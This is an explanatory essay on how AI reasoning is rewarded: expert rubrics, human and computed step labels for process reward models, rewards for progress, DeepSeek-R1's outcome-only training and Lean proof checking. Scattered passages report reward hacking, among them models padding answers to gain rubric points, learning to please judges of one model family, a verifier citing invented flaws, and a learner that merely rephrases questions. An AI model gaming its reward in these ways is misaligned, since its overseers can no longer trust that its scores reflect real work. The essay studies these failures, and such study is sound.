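Before writing any criteria, the experts restated what the user was really after. For example, someone who asks for help with his Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish doesn't want a beginner's vocabulary list. The experts also edited sample answers so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed with it. When the judge marked one poem down for alliteration because of the words "his heart", the author rewrote that criterion. They kept each criterion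 large enough to mean something instead of splitting it into the smallest possible pieces, much as Leeds does with its chunked items.

The type of task probably helped too. Someone who gives 20 instructions for a document wants all 20 followed, so a document that scores more points is usually better. But a parent with a feverish baby wants one decision, and most of the other things a rubric could list distract from it.

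*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to supervising a step. Its model rewrites a question before a search engine looks for documents, and the reward applies to the rewrite instead of the final answer. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained each grade. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria and combined them with a measure of whether the search found the answer.

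This raised two measures of search quality by up to 6 and 6.7 percent over rewards that only marked success or failure. It's hard to say how much the experts contributed, because any finer-grained reward gives the model more to learn from. Still, the experts could explain their judgements of particular examples well enough for someone to turn those explanations into a usable rubric.

It doesn't always matter whether experts write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained on physicians' HealthBench criteria scored 34.8 percent on held-out HealthBench questions, while models trained on criteria that a language model had written from reference answers scored 35.9. Training on a judge's overall rating, without criteria, gave 23.9. These scores measure coverage, which can rise while appropriateness falls. But training on criteria also improved results on a multiple-choice science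 test, where extra advice in an answer earns no credit.

### Left out, or badly added up?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the criteria. In the rubrics they studied, 90.2 percent of the weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 8.6 percent was for mistakes or things to avoid. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. An expert might notice a misleading emphasis at once even if they hadn't thought to include it in the rubric, which seems much like tacit knowledge.

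*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on the addition, but it also has a test of what was missing. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The results allow a rough division of the 28.1 lost points:

- Judging the same criteria as a whole recovered 10.7 points.
- Adding the one missing criterion, while still adding up the marks, recovered 8.2.
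- Doing both recovered 18.1.
- About 10 points remained.

The way the marks were combined accounts for somewhat more than a third of the failure, and the missing criterion accounts for a little under a third. These shares come from one small model and one judge. In the 8-billion-parameter version, judging the criteria as a whole recovered just over half the loss.

The missing criterion can be stated in one sentence. It requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' consensus criteria, which is why the researchers didn't count it as part of their own method. The physicians had also written down the standard that exposed the failure, including the warning about wordy referrals. Most of what the training rubrics lacked was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that somebody could have put into words.

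Tacit knowledge could explain at most the remaining 10 points, and judges' mistakes probably account for some of them. Of the physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as failed, Doubao-lite marked 27.5 percent as passed before the model was trained and about 45 percent afterwards. This suggests the model had partly learned to satisfy judges from the same family as the training judge.

Results from other subjects also count against tacit expertise as the main explanation. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria miss more of what people value in fiction than in law or mathematics. If unstated taste were the main problem, training on summed rubrics should have harmed writing the most. Instead, appropriateness in writing rose by 16 points, on a more general set of criteria. The researchers can't fully explain this, but the reward gave a lot of credit for merely naming things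 in medicine and very little in writing.

The family physicians in the 1999 study are a better case for tacit expertise. The questions a doctor can skip depend on everything the patient has said so far, which a list written beforehand can't cover in detail. Their examiners could still recognise and grade good interviewing. The model experiments point to a similar arrangement, in which the judge has the written criteria but gives one overall verdict.

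Step labels can go wrong in the same way as criteria. If the reward is the sum of the labels, a model can earn a point for each of several obvious, correct steps, which may outweigh getting the difficult step wrong. Uesato and colleagues gave no credit after the first major mistake. This rule works rather like grouping, because later steps can't make up for the mistake. It still rewards padding before the mistake, unless the person marking the steps can also tell when a true statement is useless.

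## Human judges of mathematical steps

People have marked AI reasoning step by step mostly in mathematics. Developers use the marks to train a process reward model, which can then score far more solutions than people could read. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built one from about 800,000 human labels.

### From marks to a score

Each labeller saw a competition problem, its correct final answer, and a solution that a version of GPT-4 had written one step to a line. The researchers withheld the reference solution so that labellers would not favour one route to the answer. The labellers chose one of three marks for each step:

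- **Positive:** the step is correct, easy to check, fits what came before and moves the solution forward.
- **Neutral:** the same, except that the step makes no progress.
- **Negative:** anything else.

For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative in each solution. They mainly saw solutions that had the wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, because the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions in roughly this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. That gain would matter more in a field like surgery, where the labellers would be surgeons with little time to spare.

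The researchers trained the reward model, itself a language model, to predict the labeller's mark for a step from the problem and the solution up to the end of that step. It outputs a probability for each mark, such as 0.60 for positive, 0.36 for neutral and 0.04 for negative. OpenAI counted neutral steps as good, so this step would score 0.96. A whole solution's score is the product of its step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is good.

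Take the problem of Anna's tickets again, with the flawed solution beside a correct one. Both end in £10, and the probabilities are invented.

| Step | Subtracts a second voucher | Divides by two |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tickets cost £30. | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2. The voucher leaves £20. | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3. £20 becomes £10. | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 4. Anna pays £10. | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| **Product** | **0.10** | **0.85** |

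The reward model scores the second solution much higher, although both answers are right. Using the lowest step score instead of the product would give 0.15 and 0.93. The product also penalises length a little. Six more harmless steps at 0.97 each would lower the second solution's score from 0.85 to 0.71, whereas padding raised scores under the medical rubrics.

### Do step labels improve final answers?

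Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had compared the two kinds of supervision the year before, with far fewer labels. They tested 91 candidate labellers on finding the first major mistake in a solution and accepted 21, who supplied 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems.

The researchers trained one language model on final answers alone and another to imitate complete written solutions. The second method is a form of process supervision because the solutions show every step. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

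| Language model trained on | Solution picked by | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

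Process supervision barely changed how often the answer was right, but it made bad reasoning behind right answers much rarer. Most of that gain came from imitating written solutions. The human step labels, isolated in the last two rows, made little difference to either kind of error.

The reward model trained on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with labels based on the final answer only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer and compare. They also built the step-label model by further training the final-answer model, so the two had a good deal in common.

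OpenAI's team used reward models only to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, and the solution that the process reward model picked was correct 78.2 percent of the time. The process reward model beat both a majority vote and an outcome reward model, which was trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent exams and competitions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 percent for the majority vote.

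Process labels hardly improved final answers in 2022 but clearly did in 2023. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. They had labels for nearly 50 times as many solutions, and they think a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

This is plausible, but neither study tested it by varying only the number of human labels. OpenAI's two large reward models learned from different sets of solutions. Its fairer comparison used the same solutions for both kinds of training, and training on process labels worked better at every dataset size. However, those labels came from the large reward model, not from people. The difficulty of the problems may also matter. Grade-school solutions have about six steps, so knowing where the mistake is saves a learner less work than it would in a longer solution.

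### Checking a step without knowing how to find it

One of OpenAI's examples is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. GPT-4 solved it about once in a thousand attempts, because the solution needs several trigonometric identities in an order that isn't obvious. One step replaces 4 sin 100° cos 100° with 2 sin 200°. Anyone who can look up the formula for sin 2θ can confirm this step. It is much harder to explain why you would choose it when many other identities also apply, but the labellers never had to. The reward model trained on their marks ranked a correct solution first out of 1,860.

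The researchers chose this example to show the method working, but it also shows why mathematics suits process supervision. Whether a line follows from earlier lines doesn't depend on how anyone thought of it. Nobody can write down a general procedure for finding such solutions, but the standard for a valid step is fairly easy to state, so premise 2 is false for validity in mathematics.

Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards sound reasoning to some extent. Mathematics also has this advantage over other fields, where bad behaviour can improve the measured result.

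Marking steps also proved more practical than correcting them. Uesato and colleagues at first asked their labellers to correct each mistaken step as well, but kept only the marks. They had found it hard to explain precisely what they wanted, and some corrections followed the reference solution even when the model had been using a different, valid method.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

The tan 100° solution also shows that a step can be valid without helping to solve the problem. Many valid steps were available at each point, and in nearly all of its attempts GPT-4 took one that didn't help.

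OpenAI's instructions required a positive step to be something a clever person might reasonably try, even if it later failed. They give the example of finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Writing out 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 helps, because the last digits begin to repeat. Continuing for long is stalling, so the labeller should switch from positive to neutral somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰. The instructions leave the exact point to her, so even a detailed written standard relied on someone's judgement of when a step had stopped being useful.

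Lightman and colleagues then discarded most of that judgement by counting neutral steps as good when they used the reward model to score solutions. When they counted neutral steps as bad instead, the share of correct answers changed by less than one percentage point. The distinction matters little for choosing between finished solutions, since a solution that reaches the right answer already contains a way to get there.

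Tacit expertise matters more when someone has to choose the next step. In the first phase of the project, labellers rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they approved. Many solutions got stuck in endless neutral steps, which were each reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". For the second phase, the researchers switched to solutions the model had already finished.

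A labeller can also fail to reward a promising step. In one published example, the task was to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model proposed factoring both numbers into primes, as the reference solution does, and the labeller marked this step neutral. A single mark is weak evidence, but here the labeller gave the most important decision no more credit than restating the problem.

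Later evidence on useless steps is mixed. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists one model trained on OpenAI's labels that scored 62.2 for judging soundness but only 48.2 for simplicity, which concerns redundant reasoning. Another model trained on the same labels scored about 51 on both.

*PRO-Step* (2026) audited labels for a system that answers questions by searching documents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but 0.12 for whether a reasoning step added "new useful information". Usefulness looks much harder to label than correctness, though the judges seem to have been AI models and reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

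You can partly avoid this difficulty by generating many solutions and keeping one whose steps are all valid, because nobody then has to recognise a promising step. But the tan 100° problem would take about a thousand attempts to get one success.

### How often labellers agree

OpenAI accepted labellers who matched the researchers' marks on at least 75 percent of a screening test. In its paper, OpenAI doesn't report how often they later agreed with one another. At DeepMind, two labellers agreed on the first wrong step 92 percent of the time in the training data, after the researchers removed the least consistent labellers.

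When the final answer was correct, DeepMind's labellers agreed 87 percent of the time on whether the reasoning contained any mistake. Most of these solutions had no mistakes, so two people assigning marks at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80 percent of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the labellers scored only 0.34, compared with 0.915 for the training data. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes with a clear-cut mistake, while the errors behind a right answer, which process supervision is most needed to catch, can be subtle.

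Even experts found it harder to label solutions to harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the first error in solutions by 12 AI models. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same verdict.

| Problems | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions | Correct answers with a wrong step |
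|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| Competition (MATH) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The table leaves out the roughly 30 percent of solutions that the researchers discarded, mostly because no three experts agreed, so the true rates of agreement were lower. The last column also shows that a wrong step in mathematics doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. On the hardest set, about half the correct answers came from solutions with a wrong step.

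Some disagreement comes from differing definitions of an error. ProcessBench counts a true but unjustified step as an error only if the gap affects whether the solution is valid. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a model trained to flag the first unjustified step. The model often flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench's experts did. Its developers suspect that the differing definitions explain most of this gap, though they haven't tested this. A better instruction sheet could settle such cases.

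ProcessBench also drew on experts' unstated judgement. It listed four broad kinds of error but told the experts to rely on their own expertise for any others. The experts only had to recognise that a step was wrong, not name the type of error, because the researchers thought sorting errors into types was intractable.

### Physics, medicine and finance

Outside mathematics, a step can be reasonable and still be wrong. "Her low blood pressure is probably due to dehydration" might be sensible for one patient and dangerous for another, depending on facts missing from the trace.

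*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a pilot in which annotators judged 18 AI reasoning traces in physics. They agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86 percent of the time on whether the trace contained an error. They named the same first error only 43 percent of the time, and came within one step of each other 64 percent of the time. An overall verdict would therefore have been fairly reliable, but a reward that depended on the exact step would have been much noisier.

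For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of process reward models in science and logic, three annotators marked each solution. Those who marked the science problems had a bachelor's degree in the subject, and all annotators could skip solutions beyond their knowledge. Skipping keeps guesses out of the data, but it may remove the cases where specialist judgement matters most.

I know of no human-labelled collection in medicine, law or finance as large as OpenAI's. The survey by Zheng and colleagues mentions process reward models for medicine and finance, but none for law. Its medical example, MedS³, started with about 8,000 human-curated examples and generated the rest of its data by automated search. That is a sensible way to save doctors' time, but it doesn't show whether doctors would agree about the steps.

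### Experts who grade whole proofs

By late 2025, some developers were asking experts to grade complete proofs instead of marking steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts working for the Chinese company DeepSeek gave each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had small errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. This is close to a global rating, since the standard fits in a few sentences and the expert weighs everything at once.

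DeepSeek used the grades to train a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score. The closer the score was to the expert's, the higher the reward:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the reasons, so the old problem with outcome supervision also applied to the judge. DeepSeek therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms as well, trained a second model on those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating of its criticisms. If an expert gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier also gave it 0.5 but cited an imaginary flaw, the reward could now fall from 1 to 0. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although those ratings came from the second model, not from experts.

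The verifier then supplied most of the reward for a model that wrote proofs. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to spot, so Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each proof several times and passed its objections to the experts. The team noticed that checking a stated objection is easier than finding one. They automated the checking of objections too, and in the last two rounds of training the models did all the labelling.

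The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded these proofs.

Researchers still test AI graders against human grades. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts separately graded 48 attempts at problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7, then settled their disagreements together. They graded each attempt using an official marking scheme and a reference solution, neither of which exists for an unsolved problem.

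### Is there a human ceiling?

In their survey, Zheng and colleagues warn that relying on human labels could put a "human ceiling" on models. They argue that as problems get harder, labellers will be unable to tell a subtle mistake from a correct new idea. Labellers will then mark down valid steps they can't follow, and the reward model will learn to do the same. The survey includes no experiment to support this argument.

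OpenAI's instructions deliberately penalised some valid steps. Labellers were supposed to need no more than about 30 seconds to check a step. If they needed pencil and paper, they were to mark the step negative because the model hadn't explained it well enough. The model could still earn a positive mark by splitting the leap into smaller steps. The rule therefore limits how far a model can jump in one step without limiting how hard a problem it can solve, provided that people can check the smaller steps.

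The ProcessBench experts' experience is better evidence for a limit. They only had to find errors, yet they hesitated when they weren't sure of the right approach, and the researchers eventually gave them reference solutions. But hesitation and disagreement don't show that experts reject good ideas. The only clear kind of mistake in the data was the opposite one, approving every step of a solution whose final answer was wrong, which happened in fewer than 1 percent of cases, mostly on Olympiad problems.

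DeepSeek's result rules out the simplest version of the claim, that a model trained on human judgements can't outperform the best humans. A judge can recognise a proof she would never have found. We can't infer from it what happens when no expert can follow the proof, because mathematicians had already solved every problem in these contests.

A more defensible claim is that human labels stop being useful where people can no longer check the work, even with reference solutions, smaller steps or an AI system that points out possible flaws. The survey recommends going further and having people manage automatic tools such as proof checkers. This limit has little to do with tacit expertise, which is knowledge that people have but struggle to put into words. A labeller who rejects a step because she can't follow it doesn't know whether the step is right.

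## Step labels computed without human judges

A labeller who can't follow a step can't mark it, and marking even easy steps takes up people's time. Many developers therefore compute step labels. The usual method is to have a model finish a partial solution several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This requires a known answer to the problem, but nobody has to state what makes a step good or even recognise a good one.

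### Counting successful continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They label a step as follows:

1. Cut the solution off after the step.
2. Have a language model finish it N times from there.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
4. Turn the number of correct answers, c, into a label.

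They tried two kinds of label:

soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Take Anna's tickets again, where the right answer is £10. The table labels one correct step and three wrong ones, with made-up counts.

| Step | Correct answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tickets cost £30. | 7 | 0.88 | 1 | Yes |
| Five tickets cost £35. | 5 | 0.63 | 1 | No |
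| The voucher adds £10 to the price. | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| The friend has a £10 voucher too, so £20 becomes £10. | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | No |

The method catches the voucher that adds to the price. But in five of the eight continuations from "£35", the model corrects 5 × 6 to 30 and carries on, so the wrong step gets the same hard label as the right one. The imaginary second voucher gets an even higher soft label because, without needing a correction, most continuations just add "Anna pays £10", which happens to be true.

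Hard labels become more lenient as the number of continuations grows. If the model repairs a wrong step with probability p in each continuation, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ after N continuations. With p at 0.1, that is 34 percent for four continuations and 57 percent for eight. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they marked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels from four continuations agreed with their marks 86 percent of the time, but more continuations made the hard labels less accurate, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human marks. The team still trained on hard labels because they were simpler to use and the resulting reward models did about as well as those trained on soft labels.

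The opposite mistake, labeling a correct step as wrong, happens on hard problems. GPT-4 solved the tan 100° problem only about once in a thousand attempts. If a correct first step left those odds unchanged, there would be a more than 99 percent chance that all eight continuations would fail and the step would get a label of 0.

Despite these errors, the labels were useful. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions without human annotators and trained a process reward model on them. When this model picked one of 256 solutions to each competition problem, its pick was correct 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 40.4 percent for an outcome reward model and 39.4 percent for a majority vote. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the process reward model raised a small model's score on such problems from 28.6 to 33.0 percent, while the outcome reward model raised it to 31.3 percent.

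The reward model trained on computed labels also beat one trained on OpenAI's human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison didn't isolate the effect of how the labels were made, because OpenAI's labellers had marked solutions by GPT-4, which differed from the solutions in this test, and the computed dataset was four times as large.

### How well the labels find mistakes

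Alibaba's Qwen team followed the same recipe with more data and was disappointed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared reward models trained on labels from continuations, from an AI judge that read each step, and from OpenAI's labellers. One test was to find the first errors in ProcessBench's solutions. Its score, called F1, combines the share of flawed solutions where the model finds the right step (a) with the share of sound solutions it approves (b):

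F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that approves everything scores zero. In the other test, the model chose one of eight solutions to a problem, and only the final answer counted.

| Source of labels | Solutions | F1, grade school | F1, hardest Olympiad set | F1, average of four sets | Correct answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
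| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, with less than a third of the data. Labels computed from continuations were best on grade-school problems but did very badly on the hardest ones. For choosing solutions, Qwen's continuation labels were the best of the four sets of labels, but a simple majority vote did better than all of them, at 66.2 percent.

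Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the second test is scored. A strict reward model loses a point when it rejects a correct answer because of a bad step, while a lenient one gains the point by accepting the answer. They checked this on ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, like Anna's second voucher. The reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located 3.8 percent of these errors on average, and the one trained on human labels located 38.2 percent. Outcome supervision misses these errors by design, so a process reward model that also misses them adds little.

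The team's explanation is that counting continuations estimates the chance of future success, while a step label should record whether the step itself is correct. Zheng and colleagues add in their ProcessBench paper that the counts depend heavily on which model writes the continuations, so the labels may not carry over to steps written by other models.

Reward models can also drift towards judging only the answer. The lowest step score has the most influence on a solution's score, and four public reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer usually is, in more than 40 percent of solutions.

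The Qwen team kept a solution only if the counts and the AI judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60 percent of the data, but training on the rest worked about as well as training on all of the AI judge's labels. With a larger pool filtered the same way, their 7-billion-parameter reward model reached an F1 of 73.5, well above the 56.5 from human labels alone. Human labels are therefore not an upper limit on performance, but the counts had to be combined with the judgments of an AI that read the steps.

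*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a reward model trained on inferred labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reject the idea that a step reward should mainly measure correctness. Its purpose, in their view, is to help the model find the right answer, and a trivial, repetitive or even incorrect step may do that. They reward the change a step makes:

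progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

In the paper's example, one step lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. Suppose the first moves it from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second from 0.20 to 0.40. A soft label would favour the first step because it credits that step with the good work before it, whereas a label based on progress would favour the second.

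This method can reward a choice that no expert could justify. In the tan 100° solution, a mathematician might only be able to say that the key identity looked promising. Suppose it raises the chance of success from one in a thousand to one in fifty. The step gets a reward of 0.019, while an equally valid identity that doesn't improve the chance of success gets none. The key identity keeps its reward even if the solution goes wrong later, whereas outcome supervision would penalise it along with every other step.

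One of OpenAI's labellers gave the same mark to a step that factored two numbers into primes and a step that restated the problem. Counting how often the model reaches the correct answer after each step could distinguish the two, if factoring made the problem easier for the model.

The method needs a second model, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover, to measure the chances of success. Using the learner's own chances would add nothing, because a standard training algorithm already accounts for them. A very weak prover fails whichever step it starts from and a very strong one succeeds, so neither shows which steps are useful.

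One way to make a prover is to sample K attempts from the learner and keep the best. If the learner succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ, provided a correct attempt is always selected when there is one. The table shows a step that raises q from 0.10 to 0.30.

| Attempts (K) | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
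| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts usually worked best when the team used progress to guide a search for solutions. Surprisingly, a prover weaker than the learner could help. A 9-billion-parameter prover guided a 27-billion-parameter model better than the larger model guided itself.

Earlier computed step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 or 2 percent. Adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7 percent over the outcome reward alone and made training about six times as fast. With a search guided by progress, the trained model also solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

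The reward still has to measure the change in the prover's chance of success. When the team rewarded a strong prover's chance of success itself, the learner ended up only rephrasing the question. This reliably earned a high reward because a strong prover can solve a rephrased question as easily as the original. Rewarding the change gives rephrasing no credit, since the chance is the same before and after.

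Rewarding progress can still reward false steps. Suppose a prover often forgets to split Anna's bill and succeeds only half the time after "£20". If adding an imaginary second voucher raises its success rate to three-quarters, that step earns 0.25. A supervisor who wants true statements would have to check for them separately.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

DeepSeek went further when it trained R1-Zero, the first of two models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It rewarded the model for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and separately for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but it did not score the reasoning itself.

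The team had tried process reward models and gives three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from AI models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it costs computing power and complicates the process.

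The list doesn't include tacit expertise, although an expert who can't say where one step ends and the next begins would make the first problem worse. The team objects to human labelling because of its cost. It accepts that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and says its own failure doesn't prove that they can't work. It gives no figures for that failure, so it's hard to tell how much better a stronger process reward model would have done.

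DeepSeek also skipped the usual first stage of training, in which a model imitates worked solutions. Guo and colleagues suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from exploring better ones. They also observed that solutions written by people often omit reflection and checking. Published solutions seldom include the approaches that failed, either. The surgeons in Clark's studies similarly left out decisions.

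R1-Zero learned these habits without imitating such solutions. Its traces grew longer during training, and it began to check its work, try other approaches and write "wait" before reconsidering a step. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to check its work without anyone first writing down how, but it doesn't show that the model learned without human expertise. The underlying model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on some web pages that contained answers by OpenAI's models. When DeepSeek tried the same training on smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully.

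R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of starter examples in a conversational, more human style. The AIME score fell to 59.0 percent at first, which the team attributes to the small number of examples, and further training raised it to 79.8 percent. DeepSeek also rewarded one feature of the reasoning itself, staying in one language. It did this to make the traces easier to read, and performance fell slightly as a result.

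Outcome rewards also have limits. DeepSeek had no reliable check for tasks such as writing, so it relied on data made by people and kept reinforcement learning short to avoid reward hacking. The algorithm DeepSeek used compares several attempts at the same question, so outcome rewards provide no training signal when every attempt fails.

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles about the price of a dish. The model had to follow a chain of comparisons between dishes, or answer "Unknown" if a link was missing. Training on outcomes alone worked poorly, but adding one correct derivation to each group of attempts helped a lot. The program that generated the puzzles could also produce the derivations, so no expert had to write them, though this works only for problems that a program has built.

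### Step judgements as a by-product

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to get step judgements from outcome rewards without counting continuations. The researchers trained a model to judge solutions written by other models. For each solution, the model writes out its reasoning, marks every step right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if not, with no reward for the step marks.

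Checking the steps should help the model predict the result, so training should reinforce careful checking. In mathematics, training on only 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. Two much stronger general models, GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, scored just over 79 without special training, and OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. In a test with a related model, training added 13.9 points when the model wrote out its thoughts before giving the labels, but only 0.7 when it gave the labels alone.

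Fan and colleagues also derive a minimum for how much the thoughts must contain about the steps. In words, it is:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the result before thinking − uncertainty due to wrong predictions − uncertainty about the result that remains once the steps are known

Suppose half of the solutions are correct, so the result carries one bit of information. A model that is wrong 5 percent of the time loses 0.29 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are right almost determines whether the answer is right, so the last term might be 0.1, which leaves at least 0.61 bits. If knowing which steps are right does little to predict the result, the last term might be 0.7, and the minimum drops to 0.01 bits.

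That fits the weaker results on tasks where AI agents search the web or use tools. On these tasks, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even if every step it took was sensible.

Thoughts that contained only the words "the answer is wrong" could also satisfy the minimum without identifying the bad step. Something like this may have happened to an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose predictions of the result kept improving while its step judgements peaked early and then got worse. The researchers suggest stopping training when the predictions level off and responses start to get shorter.

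*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for labeling steps without the known answer. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called a router picks a few parts of the network, called "experts", to process each piece of text. The researchers give a step a high score if the router puts a lot of weight on the experts it picks, especially at the start of the step, and if that weight stays steady. They then train an ordinary process reward model to predict the scores.

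Five target models used this reward model to decide which step to rewrite. On average, they scored 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than with the strongest rival, and the rivals included one trained on sampled continuations. But the reward model's score measures something like the model's confidence, and a model can be confident and wrong. To show that the score tracks step quality, the researchers rely on its correlation with the scores of other trained reward models, which also have faults.

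### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, software can check every step of a proof without a known answer or a second model's opinion. The author writes the claim and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows by a fixed rule from the definitions and earlier results.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start by writing the numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n), and that is even by definition. A proof-checking program accepts each of these steps but would reject "2m + 2n equals 2mn", however plausible the surrounding text sounded. It can check steps just as well in an attempt at a problem that nobody has solved.

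AI systems can find such proofs themselves. In an early success, Google DeepMind reported in July 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs checked in Lean. One was the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days to solve them.

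A proof-checking program would accept the same proof whether it came from a mathematician, an AI system or a lucky guess. Its result doesn't show why anyone tried a particular step, what they tried before it, or how to find the next proof. Used as a reward, it also gives every valid step the same mark, so adding seven to both sides of an equation scores as well as the idea that solves the problem. To reward the better choice, a developer still has to measure which steps lead to finished proofs.

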